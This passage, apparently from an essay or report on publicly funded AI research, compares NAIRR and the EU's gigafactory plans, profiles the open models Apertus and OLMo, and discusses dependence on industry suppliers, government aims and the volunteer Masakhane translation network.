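NAIRR's focus areas partly match this list, since they include interpretability, security and open-source models, but they do not single out needs that are unprofitable to meet. The European call matches the list less closely, because its stated aims are to strengthen industry and secure the EU's competitiveness and technological independence.

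The proposal that public institutions fund research industry neglects is sensible, but somebody has to decide what that research is, and the answer changes. Large AI companies now employ many safety researchers, so public money for some safety work may duplicate theirs. Duplication is sometimes valuable, though, because an outsider's safety test of a company's model is more credible than the company's own. The decision is easier for a language with 50,000 speakers who can't pay much, since companies have little reason to serve them.

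Public computers have already supported work of a different kind. ProtT5-XXL, the largest academically led model of its type that Besiroglu and colleagues found, was trained on protein sequences using supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model, but that was enough for its makers' scientific goal.

### Apertus and OLMo

How an institution builds a large language model shows more about its aims than computing time alone does. Two projects have built such models and published far more about their methods than companies usually do. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops OLMo.

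| | Apertus | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Mainly the Swiss state | Originally the estate and philanthropy of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft; since 2025 also NSF and Nvidia |
| Main goals | Lawful data, many languages, openness | Openness, so that others can study how a model learns |
| Languages | More than 1,800, with about 40% of the training data not in English | Mainly English |
| What others can use | Weights, code and the means to rebuild the training data | Weights, code, training data and versions saved during training |

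The Swiss team's goals affected what it built. Website owners can add a file asking automated programs not to collect their pages. The team applied these requests retroactively, removing a site's text even from older collections if the site had objected by the time the team checked. It also filtered out personal information and changed the training procedure so that the model would memorize less text word for word. Few companies have reason to limit themselves this much while their rivals don't. The Swiss researchers also found that respecting such requests hardly reduces a model's general knowledge, though the loss can be greater in specialized subjects where publishers block collection. Research like this helps show how a rule on training data would affect a model's performance.

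The Swiss researchers say in their technical report that Apertus comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual benchmarks. At its release, it was well behind the leading commercial models in areas such as mathematics and programming. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 came close to open-weight models of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Both teams pursue other goals in addition to performance, but they still report standard scores because few people would adopt their models without them.

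Both projects have far fewer users than ChatGPT. The telecommunications company Swisscom offers Apertus to its business customers, and anyone can download it. OLMo is most useful to researchers, who can trace its output back to the text it was trained on, which is impossible with most commercial models. A clinic might also prefer a model it can inspect and keep on its own computers, but Apertus and OLMo are language models, so the clinic would still need another system to turn speech into text.

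OLMo also shows that philanthropic money isn't always independent of the industry. Paul Allen, who first funded Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, made his fortune at Microsoft. In 2025 Nvidia contributed $77 million to a project led by Ai2, slightly more than the $75 million from NSF. Outsiders can examine nearly everything about OLMo, so these ties are no reason to distrust it. But Nvidia sells chips for training large models, so it benefits when more people train them.

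### Public money and the same suppliers

Public programs depend on large companies for much of what they offer, and they can't count on resources that a donor may withdraw. NAIRR's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which provide models or cloud computing. By September 2025 the cloud offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia were "on pause", and they still were in January 2026.

Another of Michael and Middelkoop's model proposals, which they label excellent, requests $16,000 instead of computers. The money would be spent over a year on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which would answer questions on a website with about a million monthly users. (The applicants' own prices give a monthly cost of $1,375, not the $1,335 they state.) The website's users may benefit a great deal, but the public resource buys a company's product, and the researchers learn little about how to build an alternative.

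Companies also help allocate the resources. After reviewers approve a proposal, a committee with representatives of every provider matches it to a machine or service. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the other partners. This helps protect researchers whose projects might embarrass one of those partners, but the option isn't available to researchers who need access to a company's model to study it.

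Europe's gigafactories will have similar suppliers. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, to secure hardware for the projects. CEPS (2025), a think tank in Brussels, warns of an "Nvidia dependency trap". If every public computer uses the same kind of chip, ideas that run badly on it will also do badly in public research, as in Hooker's hardware lottery. NAIRR reduces this risk a little by including several unusual designs, such as machines from Cerebras and Graphcore.

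### What governments want

Governments also have their own aims. NSF presents NAIRR as a way to keep the United States competitive in the "global AI race", and its new operations center supports the Genesis Mission, a White House program to speed up science with AI. McNeil reports that European leaders fear other countries could use Europe's dependence on foreign technology against it.

National rivalry can serve the public, because a hospital that relies on a foreign cloud provider could lose its service in a political dispute. It can even help small languages, as Switzerland had a national reason to include Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak, in Apertus. But a race with another country also encourages governments to measure success by who has the larger computer or the higher score. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese government-sponsored laboratories give researchers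 exceptional support for training large models. This support may narrow the divide between companies and other laboratories there, but it doesn't show that the research serves the public better.

Military and police uses are a more serious concern. David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman, whom Kou and colleagues cite, analyzed US Department of Defense grant calls and argue that the label "basic research" often obscures military purposes. Governments are also customers for the computer vision work that Kalluri and colleagues traced into surveillance patents. Methods for combining sensitive data from several sources, one of NAIRR's focus areas, would help doctors who study a rare disease, but they would also help an agency that wanted to link people's records. None of the projects that NSF highlights involves surveillance, but the rules leave it to reviewers to notice the difference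 between such uses.

### When speakers choose the goals

Some critics conclude that neither companies nor governments should set the objectives alone. Kalluri argued in a 2020 essay in Nature that people should ask how AI shifts power, and that those affected by a system should be able to investigate, influence and reject it.

Masakhane, a volunteer network of people working on language technology for African languages, comes close to this in practice. In 2020 Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of other members described how it built machine translation systems. Translators, linguists, programmers and people with no formal training in the subject worked on languages they spoke, with shared code and online help. They produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and people judged the translations for about a third of those languages.

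The members built new benchmarks because without a shared test nobody could tell whether translation into their languages was improving. They changed who picked the languages and who judged the results. A speaker notices when a grammatical translation uses a word that no one in the region would say, but a standard automatic score may not reflect this.

The project's volunteers needed free time, a decent internet connection and usually a shared language such as English, so they were not representative of the speakers as a whole. Many of the models learned from translated texts published by the Jehovah's Witnesses, one of the few sources that covered so many languages. These religious texts were poor training for uses such as translating a medical consultation, and the collection later became unavailable because of copyright. Volunteers also relied on free computing time from Google, which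 was enough for small translation models but not for large ones. Even after a benchmark exists, somebody still has to turn a model into a working product and maintain it.

Public programs could supply some of what volunteers lack. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a "marketplace" that would connect people who have data and problems with students looking for a project or thesis topic. The clinic could have posted its request there, and NAIRR's start-up allocation might have covered the first experiments. The students would still have needed the patients' consent to record them, an examiner willing to accept a system built from familiar parts, and someone to maintain it after they graduated.
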